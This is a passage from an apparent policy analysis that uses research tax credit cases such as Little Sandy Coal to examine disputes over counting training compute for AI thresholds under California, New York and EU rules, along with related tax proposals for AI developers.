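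The company appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), Judge Michael Brennan agreed that newness was the wrong measure but disagreed about the welders. He thought Judge Halpern had wrongly applied the distinction between doing research and supporting it to the definition of research. That distinction comes from the part of section 41 on which expenses a company can claim. Brennan pointed to the regulation's shredding-blade example, which does not separate making the blades from testing them. He held that building a pilot model can count in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction if the company uses the model to evaluate alternatives by the scientific method.

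Little Sandy Coal still lost, because it had not shown that it used the ships in that way. After finishing the tanker, the yard measured how much water the ship displaced, which indicates how much cargo it can carry. Judge Halpern had thought this survey might partly test the design. Judge Brennan saw it as a check that the vessel met the customer's specifications, like the yard's tests on the dry dock. There was some evidence for his view. A Coast Guard inspector who had visited the yard several times a year for ten years could not recall a survey that had led the yard to change a design.

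EY criticized the appeals court for requiring the scientific method, because the Treasury had given up on prescribing a fixed method. A strict reading of that requirement would reduce the numerator for many companies, even those whose model builders now count toward it. The decision was therefore less generous to manufacturers than its ruling on pilot models suggests.

### What the company lost by claiming whole ships

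Judge Halpern had "no doubt" that designing the two vessels had involved some experimentation. The appeals court thought that the tanker's stern notch and towing bridle and the dry dock's side plate might have qualified as separate parts. Neither court could use the shrinking-back rule, because the company had not divided its engineers' pay by vessel, let alone by part. Because the two vessels represented all 11, the company received no credit.

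If the whole tanker had passed, the company could have counted about $6.4 million in production wages and supplies. A claim for just the bridle and the notch would have covered only a fraction of that, and it would have required detailed records that the company had no other reason to keep. The result was harsh for a company that had probably done some qualifying research, but most of the money it claimed had paid for steel and labor in vessels that its customers were buying anyway.

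### One project, three percentages

How courts count the welders' wages matters well beyond shipbuilding. The National Association of Manufacturers (2022), in a brief supporting the company's appeal, reported that carmakers typically build 50 to 70 prototypes for each new development program, at $250,000 to $1 million each. That comes to between $12.5 million and $70 million per program. Unlike either court, the association argued that people who build prototypes support research without doing it, so their wages belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator. If the judges counted the work as research, the association wanted the wages in both.

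Suppose a company pays $1 million in wages to develop a machine: $300,000 for evaluating designs, $500,000 for building a pilot model, $100,000 for testing it, and $100,000 for other research that is not experimentation.

| Reading | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Tax Court: model building in the denominator only | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 40 percent |
| National Association of Manufacturers: model building in neither half | $400,000 | $500,000 | 80 percent |
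| Seventh Circuit: model building in both halves, if the company used the model to evaluate alternatives | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 90 percent |

The project fails under the Tax Court's reading but passes under the other two, which let the company claim all $1 million, including the builders' wages. The regular credit is usually worth about 10 percent of the amount claimed, so the choice of reading is worth about $100,000. Under the manufacturers' reading, the project is exactly at the 80 percent threshold, so with one more dollar of other research the company would lose the whole claim, unless it could qualify part of the project by shrinking back.

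Judge Brennan objected that under the Tax Court's reading the result depends on the price of the model. A working car costs far more to make than models of a plastic fork, and he saw no reason why that should decide what counts as research. His own reading for the Seventh Circuit also depends on price to some extent. If the other research in the example cost $300,000 instead of $100,000, the evaluation and testing alone would be 57 percent of the total. Adding the $500,000 model raises the figure to 75 percent, and an $800,000 model would raise it to 80. An expensive model makes the test harder to pass under the Tax Court's reading and easier under the Seventh Circuit's, while its price makes no difference under the reading the manufacturers preferred.

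Judge Brennan rejected that reading. He reasoned that companies build pilot models, by definition, to resolve uncertainty, and he found it odd to say that building one is not research. His decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A company elsewhere could still face the Tax Court's version of the test.

### What did the number settle?

The 80 percent figure removed some disputes. In Little Sandy Coal, nobody argued about whether "substantially all" meant 60 percent or 95 percent, or whether a good experiment on one part could qualify an otherwise routine ship. A company that clearly passes does not have to separate experimentation from the remaining fifth of its research. Judge Halpern could also use the figure to show that, on his reading, the tanker would fail even if he accepted everything the company said about its engineers. Without it, he would have had to decide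 how much was enough as well as whether the welders counted.

A drawback of a fixed threshold is that the whole credit can depend on what is counted. Little Sandy Coal suggests that AI developers and regulators will similarly accept a figure such as 10^26 operations and argue about which operations to include, though this is an inference from a tax case. The incentives would be simpler than in the shipyard's case, where including more work could raise or lower the fraction. Including more operations can only raise a total, so a developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold will always want to count fewer.

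## What disputes should a training-compute threshold expect?

A developer has to calculate a model's training compute from the computing it did over many months, because the total can't be determined from the finished model. It must first decide which of that computing was training. California, New York and the European Commission have each written rules for this, and researchers and an industry body have proposed others. These rules and proposals can produce totals that differ by more than half for the same model.

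### Which operations count as training?

Most of the computing goes into a few activities. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it toward whatever earned a high score. A developer may also use synthetic data, which is training material that a model wrote. Developers also abandon some runs because something goes wrong or another design looks better.

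Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model's training-compute total "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The list does not include synthetic data or abandoned runs. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), its version of the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same wording.

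A court might have to decide whether that list is complete. In statutes, "include" usually introduces examples, and SB 53 tells courts to construe the act liberally in line with its purposes. Both points favor a state attorney general who argues for a larger compute total. A developer would answer that a run it abandoned did not train the model it released.

The EU has more detailed rules. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble mentions pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". A developer that generates 100 private samples of text and trains on the best ten should count the computing for all 100, because it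 needed all of them to find the ten. A developer that merges existing models or starts from their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should also count the computing that trained those models.

The Commission does not count computing used to run tests that only diagnose a model, to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, or to train helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, and computing that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

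In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned runs and parent models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say that figure left out the training of a stronger model that V3 learned from. They would exempt open models and data that others released for free, and work that only reduces risks to society.

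They also criticize guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the guidance would count only end-to-end training and leave out abandoned branches. The Forum's members include companies that these laws regulate, so those companies benefit from smaller totals. One of the three critics works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

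### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For common kinds of large language model, the European Commission suggests estimating six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The final pretraining run therefore takes about 6×10^25 operations. The developer also uses 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, 1.5×10^25 on generating private synthetic data, and 3×10^25 on abandoned runs.

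| Computing | Operations | California and New York | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, as they describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Synthetic data | 1.5×10^25 | Not on the list | Counts if private | Counts | Unclear |
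| Abandoned runs | 3×10^25 | Not on the list | Usually left out | Counts | Left out |
| Total | 12.5×10^25 | 8×10^25, or up to 12.5×10^25 if the list only gives examples | 9.5×10^25 | 12.5×10^25 | At most 9.5×10^25 |

Adding the items one at a time gives 6, 8, 9.5 and 12.5×10^25, so the total passes 10^26 only when the abandoned runs are added. Under the clear words of the two state laws, the total is 8×10^25, which is 20 percent below the threshold. If Little Sandy Coal is a guide, this developer and a state attorney general would probably argue over whether the abandoned runs count, not over the 10^26 figure.

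The model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations however its compute is counted, but a model trained with a tenth as much compute would raise the same problem. The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent, a margin about as large as the abandoned runs. A developer could therefore report 9.5×10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was more than 1.2×10^25.

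Some of that error comes from the method. A developer can also estimate its compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. About 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 100 days at half their peak speed, would perform 6×10^25 operations. If the true share was 40 percent, the total would be 4.8×10^25. The Commission's rules count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The California and New York laws count both integer and floating-point operations but have no rule on precision and state no margin of error.

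### Should abandoned runs count?

Suppose a developer trains four models and releases the best one. The Commission's reasoning about synthetic data would support counting all four runs, because the developer used them all to find that model, just as it needed 100 samples of text to find the best ten. But the Commission's exception for lessons that humans learned would support excluding the three rejected runs, because they contributed to the released model only through what the engineers learned. If the developer had instead continued training from a checkpoint of an abandoned run, the compute used to reach that checkpoint would clearly count.

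The narrower count seems to suit the purpose of a compute threshold better. Lawmakers use compute as a rough sign of what a model can do, and a run that contributed nothing to the model is little evidence of that. Under a broad count, a clumsy developer could come under the law while a careful one with an equally capable model did not. Much early research also serves several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some of it will be hard to assign to one. The advantage of their approach is that officials don't have to find out why each run ended.

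Norwest and Union Carbide both earned research credits for projects that failed. An AI developer could, in principle, claim an abandoned run as experimentation on its tax return and leave the same run out of its training compute. These positions would be consistent because the credit is for attempting the research, while the threshold is meant to indicate what the finished model can do.

### Computing that does two jobs

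Computing that a developer would have done anyway for another reason is harder to classify. Suppose a company's chatbot answers millions of customers, and the company later trains its next model on those conversations. The computing used to generate the answers might count under the European Commission's general rule, because the answers are non-public text written by a model. The company would say that it did this computing to serve customers and would have done it without any plan to train on the results.

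In Union Carbide, the courts refused to count raw materials that the company would have used anyway, so it lost most of its claim. The case suggests that AI developers will ask for the same distinction, which would help them by keeping the compute they ordinarily use to serve customers out of their training totals.

Safety work raises a similar problem. Under the Commission's rules, a developer can leave evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, out of its compute count. But any computing that directly changes the model's parameters counts, including training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training so that a threshold does not discourage it. They would require developers to justify each exemption in an auditable report, because some companies describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

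An exemption like this would probably produce disputes like the one over Little Sandy Coal's lead engineer, whose time the company could not divide between experiments and other work. A single training run may teach a model both to refuse help with weapons and to follow ordinary instructions more closely, and the developer may have no good way to divide the operations between the two. The exemption would not matter in the invented example, because the total under the proposed principles would still be 10.5×10^25 even if all the reinforcement learning were safety work.

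### When does a modified model become a new one?

Developers usually keep training a model after releasing it, then release new versions and variants for different customers. Neither the American laws nor the European Commission's guidelines restart the compute count for each version. The Commission treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's life and anything the same developer later does to it as part of the same model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would presumably share one total.

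A developer therefore has to keep counting compute after release. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the total before pretraining starts and, if the estimate meets the threshold, notify the Commission then. If the estimate is lower, the developer must still monitor the total, because later training may bring the model to the threshold after customers have begun to use it.

The tax counterpart of the model is the business component. The company identifies the component, and if the whole does not qualify for the credit, the shrinking-back rule lets it try a smaller part. A compute law has no use for such a rule, since splitting a model into parts would only hide its total compute. But developers have some say over what counts as a new version. In California, they must publish a report on each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does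 not define that phrase. A large developer must instead explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, and the attorney general can sue if it does not follow that framework.

In the Cajun Industries case, the construction company lost its credits partly because it had not clearly defined its business components. Under the California law, vagueness would instead favor the developer, since the attorney general would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a loose criterion. One likely dispute is therefore over an update that a developer calls minor but outsiders consider a new product. This prediction depends on how precisely developers write their frameworks.

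### Who is the developer of a modified model?

Many companies modify models that someone else trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model, and therefore responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 6×10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be 2×10^25. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. It thinks few modifications reach a third now and more will later.

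The Commission considers a modified model to pose systemic risk if the original does. In that case, the new provider must notify the Commission. The new provider's documentation duties cover only what it changed.

The company may not know the original model's training compute, which the rule depends on, because developers often keep it confidential. If the company can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3×10^24 operations. In the example, a company that did not know the original model's training compute would face a cutoff one-sixth as high as a company that did.

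A company would therefore want to show that it could work out the original total. Union Carbide had the opposite incentive in its tax case. It benefited from uncertainty, and the judge held that it could not ignore information already available from its supplier. The case suggests that companies and the Commission will argue under the one-third rule about whether published figures, chip counts or outside estimates were good enough to use.

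It may also be unclear who modified the model. A business can pay a model's original developer to fine-tune it on the business's data, using the developer's computers. The European Commission would decide such cases one by one and suggests looking at who controls the weights. The research credit's rule on funded research raises a similar question about work under contract, and in the Adrian Smith case the answer differed among one company's contracts. AI companies and their customers will probably write contracts with the Commission's test in mind.

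The American laws are less clear about modified models. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 3×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23. The result seems to be a frontier model, because the total includes "the original training run" as well as the fine-tuning. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing, and the start-up used a tiny fraction of it, so it is probably not a frontier developer. The opposite reading would impose duties on thousands of small firms, and the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening such firms.

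The original New York law also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the 2026 amendment dropped that provision, along with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. A developer could cite the deletion as evidence that New York did not want to count the larger model's training.

### What about the computing after training?

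A model also uses computing each time it answers a question, which developers call inference. Recent models can use a lot of it, for instance by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order and a British code of practice and found that none attaches a duty to inference. In Ansari's illustration, a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly. These numbers are not measurements, but more inference can in fact make up for less training.

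The boundary between training and inference is also not always clear. During reinforcement learning, the model generates answers in the same way as it does for a customer, so the same kind of operation can be training or inference, depending on what the company does with the output.

Adding inference to the total would create a different problem, because the total would then mostly measure how much the model is used. A model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 2×10^11 operations to produce one token. If it produced a trillion tokens a day, it would pass 10^26 operations in about 500 days, regardless of its abilities. A limit on the computing used for each answer would come closer to measuring ability, but the customer or the company running the model often chooses that amount, and it can change from one question to the next.

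Training compute still matters when models use more inference. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a model with more training compute tends to do better for any fixed amount of inference. But researchers have described several ways to build a capable model while staying under a training threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model itself. Officials in California and New York cannot, because the definitions in their laws depend on training compute alone.

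### How many models are over the line?

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, and the estimates conflict. The research group Epoch AI is the usual source. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reported that Epoch had counted 12 notable models above 10^25 operations in April 2026. A month later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) put Epoch's count at more than 30. Both reports are second-hand. Developers are unlikely to have released some twenty such models in a month, so much of the gap probably comes from different ways of choosing which models to count.

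Fewer models are above 10^26. Maldonado names Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first. She cites Epoch's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, probably no more than about 30 exist at the end of 2026. They come from far fewer companies, since each leading developer has trained several.

Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred. Whether that matters depends on who trains them. If fifteen large companies trained all two hundred, the number of regulated firms would not grow much, especially where the main duties also depend on a company's revenue.

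### The case for a compute threshold

The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The developer must reserve chips and plan the data, so it already has most of the figures. A capability trigger usually requires a trained model, and experts may disagree about the tests. The European Commission also values compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data into one figure.

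Arnold and Bernardo accept that any threshold is arbitrary at the margin, but they expect most developers to know which side they fall on, because developers' compute totals often differ by a factor of ten or more. They recommend using compute as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do.

The invented example gives a rough idea of how many developers would have reason to dispute the count. Its broadest total is about twice the final run. If other developers divide their compute in similar proportions, the choice of method matters only for models whose final run takes between 4.8×10^25 and 10^26 operations. Smaller models stay under 10^26 on any count, and larger ones reach it on the final run alone. A leading developer will soon train models well beyond this range. Disputes are most likely to come from companies whose first large model falls inside it.

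Trinity and Little Sandy Coal had less room to avoid the problem, because shipbuilding always mixes design with routine work and a percentage test does not get easier to meet as a yard grows. Both sued over sums that were large for them. A developer near the American threshold may have much less at stake, because the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million for a first violation.

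The EU's lower threshold covers more companies and carries larger fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The first serious dispute over a compute total therefore seems more likely in the EU than in the United States. The public may not hear of it, because private talks could settle most disagreements, as they do in tax. The AI Office has held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025.

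### How does the number change?

The 80 percent test has not needed updating for new technology because it is a fraction. Better tools may make both experiments and routine work cheaper, but the test still compares one with the other. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve, because more companies can afford 10^25 operations and the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. The first change is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it.

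In the EU, Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had lobbied for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision.

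The revision has been slow. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, citing an internal note, that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. Ansari listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September.

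The Commission can also change which models a threshold covers without changing the number, by rewriting the guidelines on what counts toward it. Its guidelines have already changed quickly on the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations. The final version, a few months later, set it at 10^23. The Commission explained that the smaller models behind the first figure came from academic and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover. The reason is sensible, but a tenfold change within months makes planning difficult.

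The Treasury's 2001 reversal on the discovery test suggests that if a change in the counting rules brings a developer's model under the Act, the developer will cite the earlier rules against the Commission. The Commission would respond that it always described its list of exclusions as open to change.

California took a more cautious approach. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The legislature told the department to prefer simple definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations, which prevents an agency from widening the law by itself, a common fear that Arnold and Bernardo identify. They also suggest a compromise that would let an agency change the numerical threshold, but only within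 a purpose stated in the statute.

New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the California revenue test. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models. From 2028, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish yearly reports that may recommend further changes.

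The New York State Assembly also gave that office power to issue regulations implementing the law. The office probably could not change 10^26, which is in the statute, but it could decide whether abandoned runs and synthetic data count. California officials have no comparable power over the definition, so the question there would go to the attorney general and the courts. The two states could then read the same sentence differently, as the Tax Court and the Seventh Circuit did with the welders' wages in Little Sandy Coal. A developer whose total is 8×10^25 on one reading and 12.5×10^25 on the other might be a frontier developer in New York but not in California.

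## Where do research-tax definitions already reach AI developers?

An AI developer that has to decide which operations count as training under California law must also decide, often for the same project, which costs count as research on its federal tax return. Officials have published very little on how the old tax definitions apply to AI models. Developers and policy researchers have proposed changes to tax law and AI law that would carry over some of the old tax disputes.

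### Is training a model research?

A developer classifies its costs once for the ordinary deduction and again for the research credit. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to deduct the cost of US research over five years. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction in a new section 174A, though companies must still deduct the cost of foreign research over fifteen years. Section 174A treats all spending on software development as research, even if the work involved no uncertainty, while the credit still requires the full four-part test.

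Neither section mentions AI models. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* quotes the tax code's general definition of software, "any program designed to cause a computer to perform a desired function". The code that runs a model easily fits this definition, but the weights fit less well, because nobody wrote them as a program and the definition generally excludes databases. Whether weights count as software may not matter for most training costs, because a developer can usually show the ordinary kind of uncertainty, since it does not know in advance which design or mixture of data will work best.

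The generous treatment of software could hurt a company that claims the credit. The 80 percent test is based on experimentation's share of all the research on a component, and routine programming may now count as research. Suppose a company pays $700,000 in wages for experiments, $150,000 for other research and $300,000 for routine coding. Counting the routine coding would lower experimentation's share from 82 percent to 61 percent, and the company would fail the test. A court might avoid this result by reading the two sections separately. Businesses have been asking for regulations under section 174A, most recently in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Recommendations for Items to be Included on the 2026–2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026).

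Much of model development resembles the regulation's examples of experimentation. Engineers train small models with different designs, compare their scores and use the best design for a larger run. The final run is harder to classify. It can cost more than all the earlier experiments, and it produces the model that customers will use, much as Little Sandy Coal's yard built a barge that its customer had ordered. Citing that case, the IRS would probably argue that the experiments ended before the final run began. The developer would answer that nobody knows how a full-size model will behave until it exists, and that engineers test it and change the settings during the run.

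The developer would have one advantage over the shipyard if EY is right that cloud hosting payments stay out of the 80 percent calculation, because an expensive training run would not outweigh the engineers' wages. But Section 41 also excludes routine data collection, so the IRS may challenge the wages of people who label training examples.

### When an AI tool writes the code

Companies in every industry now use AI tools to write software, but two KPMG advisers found no guidance or case law on how the credit applies to this work. Their article, *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), argues that the uncertainty moves from the details of the code to the design of the whole system. For example, an engineer may not know which of three designs offered by an AI tool will cope with unpredictable traffic. Testing all three, rather than accepting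 the first, looks like experimentation.

The advisers also suggest treating a bug as a failed experiment whose hypothesis was that the AI's code would work. They would retitle a ticket about a crashing page "Failed Experiment" and describe the hypothesis in it. This suggestion is less convincing, because although some debugging is real investigation, retitling the ticket doesn't make it so. Phoenix Design Group lost even though it described its work in the language of the scientific method.

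Better AI tools could also make it harder to show uncertainty. If the Union Carbide rule on a supplier's information also covers AI tools, the IRS could argue that a company has no uncertainty about a question its coding tool would immediately answer correctly. The company could reply that the tool is often wrong, so it had to test the answer.

Companies that rely on AI agents may also have fewer wages to claim, because they will pay for computing or an AI service instead. Section 41's closest category for that spending is payments for the right to use computers.

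### A rule for mainframes

The 1981 credit covered payments to use any kind of equipment in research. In 1986 Congress limited this to payments for the use of computers, which it expected to help small businesses that could not afford their own. In 1989 the Treasury added the conditions that someone else must own and operate the computer, that it must be off the company's premises, and that the company must not be its primary user. These conditions suited the way many companies used computers at the time, sharing a central machine through terminals.

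An article in The Tax Adviser by KPMG contributors notes that the section 41 rules define neither "computer" nor "primary user". The IRS's June 2025 audit guide only repeats the statute. The article suggests that a primary user might be one that uses the computer more than half the time, but raises the question of how a cloud customer could tell whether it does.

Even with a 50 percent line, the answer would depend on what counts as the computer. Suppose a developer reserves 14,000 chips for 100 days in a data center that has 100,000. It is the only user of those chips during the 100 days, but over a full year it uses about 27 percent of their time and less than 4 percent of the time of all the chips in the data center. The developer is the primary user only on the first measure. The welders' wages in Little Sandy Coal raised the same kind of problem.

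### What OpenAI asked the Treasury for

In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule on rented computers. Andrew Leahey, a tax law professor, supported the request in a Bloomberg Tax column, *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). He argues that AI developers reserve chips for ordinary reasons, such as security and performance. If exclusive use makes developers the primary users, the rule denies them the credit for real purchases from an outside supplier.

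Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its estimate of its computing bill by more than $250 billion between February and July. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Much of this computing will serve customers and so cannot qualify for the credit. But if a developer spent $10 billion a year on rented computers for qualified research, a 10 percent credit would be worth $1 billion, nearly 3 percent of the credit's current annual cost for all claimants.

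A company with no income tax to pay generally has to carry its research credits forward to a profitable year, so an AI developer that is losing money may have to wait to benefit from them. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026).

The objection to a credit for rent is that a company that reserves a data center for most of the center's useful life may effectively own it. The 1989 conditions were meant to stop companies from moving their own equipment elsewhere and claiming the rent. Section 41 gives no credit for buying a computer, and the tax code already helps owners in other ways. In the Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Code Already Has An AI Policy*, Brosy and Patel calculate that the largest cloud companies face a tax rate of minus 46 percent on computing equipment they buy with borrowed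 money. A credit for the customer's rent would be a second subsidy for the same machines, although the provider and the customer might share it through the rental price.

Leahey would ask who bears the risks of owning the computer instead of who uses it. If the provider owns, runs and houses the equipment and bears those risks, the IRS would presume that the customer is buying a service. The IRS could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the customer loses money if the chips fall in value.

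This is a better test of ownership, but it would not be simple to apply. A developer that promises to pay for ten years of computing, whether it needs it or not, has taken on much of the owner's risk without owning a chip. Judge Weiler faced a similar question about risk in the Adrian Smith case and had to read the architects' contracts one at a time. The IRS would probably have to do the same with cloud contracts.

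The Treasury does not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's request or proposed new rules by December 2026. The IRS had invited suggestions for its 2026–2027 work plan by May 29, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS, Treasury Call for Recommendations on Regulatory Plan* (2026), but OpenAI did not write until mid-June. The Chamber of Commerce submitted its list on time but did not include rented computers. The administration had also cut the plan sharply the year before to focus on deregulation and the 2025 tax law.

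If the Treasury does act, its new rule should be fairly secure in court because Congress expressly left the treatment of rented computers to regulations, which matters more since *Loper Bright*. OpenAI's other tax request would require legislation. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company asked for a 35 percent credit for chip manufacturing to be extended to AI data centers. If both requests succeeded, the owner of a data center might earn one credit for building it and its customer another for using it.

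### A tax credit for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a separate 25 percent credit for frontier developers' research on AI security and responsible development. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel makes the same economic argument that supports the research credit. He cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20 percent of its computing to a safety team, which it disbanded within a year.

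The developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and keep a public plan for dangerous capabilities. The publication requirement is promising because, unlike the discovery test, it requires only something an auditor can check, and it lets other firms benefit from the research.

The eight qualifying areas are much less clear because they name subjects and goals without requiring uncertainty or experimentation. Section 41 would exclude some work in these areas outright.

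| Work | Area that might cover it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot to follow instructions more closely | AI alignment | It also makes the product easier to sell |
| Protecting company servers against intruders | AI security | Most large companies do this anyway |
| Writing a risk policy and holding review meetings | AI governance | Section 41 excludes research on management methods |
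| Redesigning a chat window after a customer survey | Human-AI collaboration | Section 41 excludes market research |
| Making a model fail less often on customers' tasks | AI safety | Reliability is part of ordinary product quality |

As in Norwest, experts would probably rank these projects in much the same order but disagree about where to set the cutoff. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies on the definitions. Given how long they took to define "discovering", Congress would be wise to settle more of the wording first.

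Haykel's example also leaves unclear whether the company receives a tax credit or an income exemption. The company earns $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research, and he describes the resulting $10 million as the tax-exempt part of its income. A $10 million credit would save the company $10 million in tax, but exempting $10 million of income would save it only $2.1 million at the 21 percent corporate rate, about 5 percent of what it spent.

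The example also applies the 25 percent to all qualifying spending, not just the increase. A company that spent $40 million in both years would get nothing, but if it spent one more dollar this year, it would get about $10 million. The research credit avoids that jump by applying only to spending above a base.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

If lawmakers chose which companies to regulate by their research budgets instead of defining frontier models, developers would still have to say what counts as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating large developers as companies. They object to compute thresholds for reasons beyond the difficulty of counting operations. OpenAI's o1-mini did better at coding and math than many frontier models in 2024, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations.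 Some risks also do not come from any single model, such as a company failing to protect a secret algorithm or letting in a saboteur through careless employee checks.

They also argue that a trigger based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. If the law covered the whole company, it could require regular reports on everything the company trains or uses, and nobody would need to decide whether an update was a new model. Banking regulation often works this way, since a bank's risks depend on its daily operations.

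As an illustration, they draft a trigger for any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to this year. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person, or better. Several disputes under sections 41 and 174 would probably follow this trigger into AI law:

- *Purpose.* A company that trains a model on varied scientific data could say that it only wanted a tool for chemists. The argument over the aim of "discovering information" lasted for years.
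- *Shared costs.* Engineers may work on research and customer service in the same week, like Little Sandy Coal's lead engineer. Trinity's insurance bills raised the related question of how much overhead belongs to research.
- *Equipment.* Section 174 counts yearly depreciation, not the purchase price. If a company buys $3 billion of chips, uses them for five years and devotes half their time to research, it spends $1.5 billion on research by the first year's purchase price but $300 million a year by depreciation.
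- *Work for a client.* When one company pays another to train a model, each would prefer the spending to belong to the other. In Adrian Smith, the architects wanted the research to be theirs.

A spending trigger would not need the process of experimentation test or the 80 percent test, because routine training would count as much as inventive training. Officials could also compare the spending a developer reports to the AI regulator with the research spending on its tax return, since the developer has an incentive to understate the first and overstate the second. The two figures would not match exactly, partly because the credit leaves out foreign research, but the developer would have to explain a big gap. Tax returns are confidential, so the AI law would have to require developers to hand over the figures.

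Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries, and they point to existing rules on common control as an answer. Section 41 already has such a rule, which treats companies under common control as a single taxpayer. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer for a world in which much smaller firms can build dangerous models.

### What a revenue line avoids and misses

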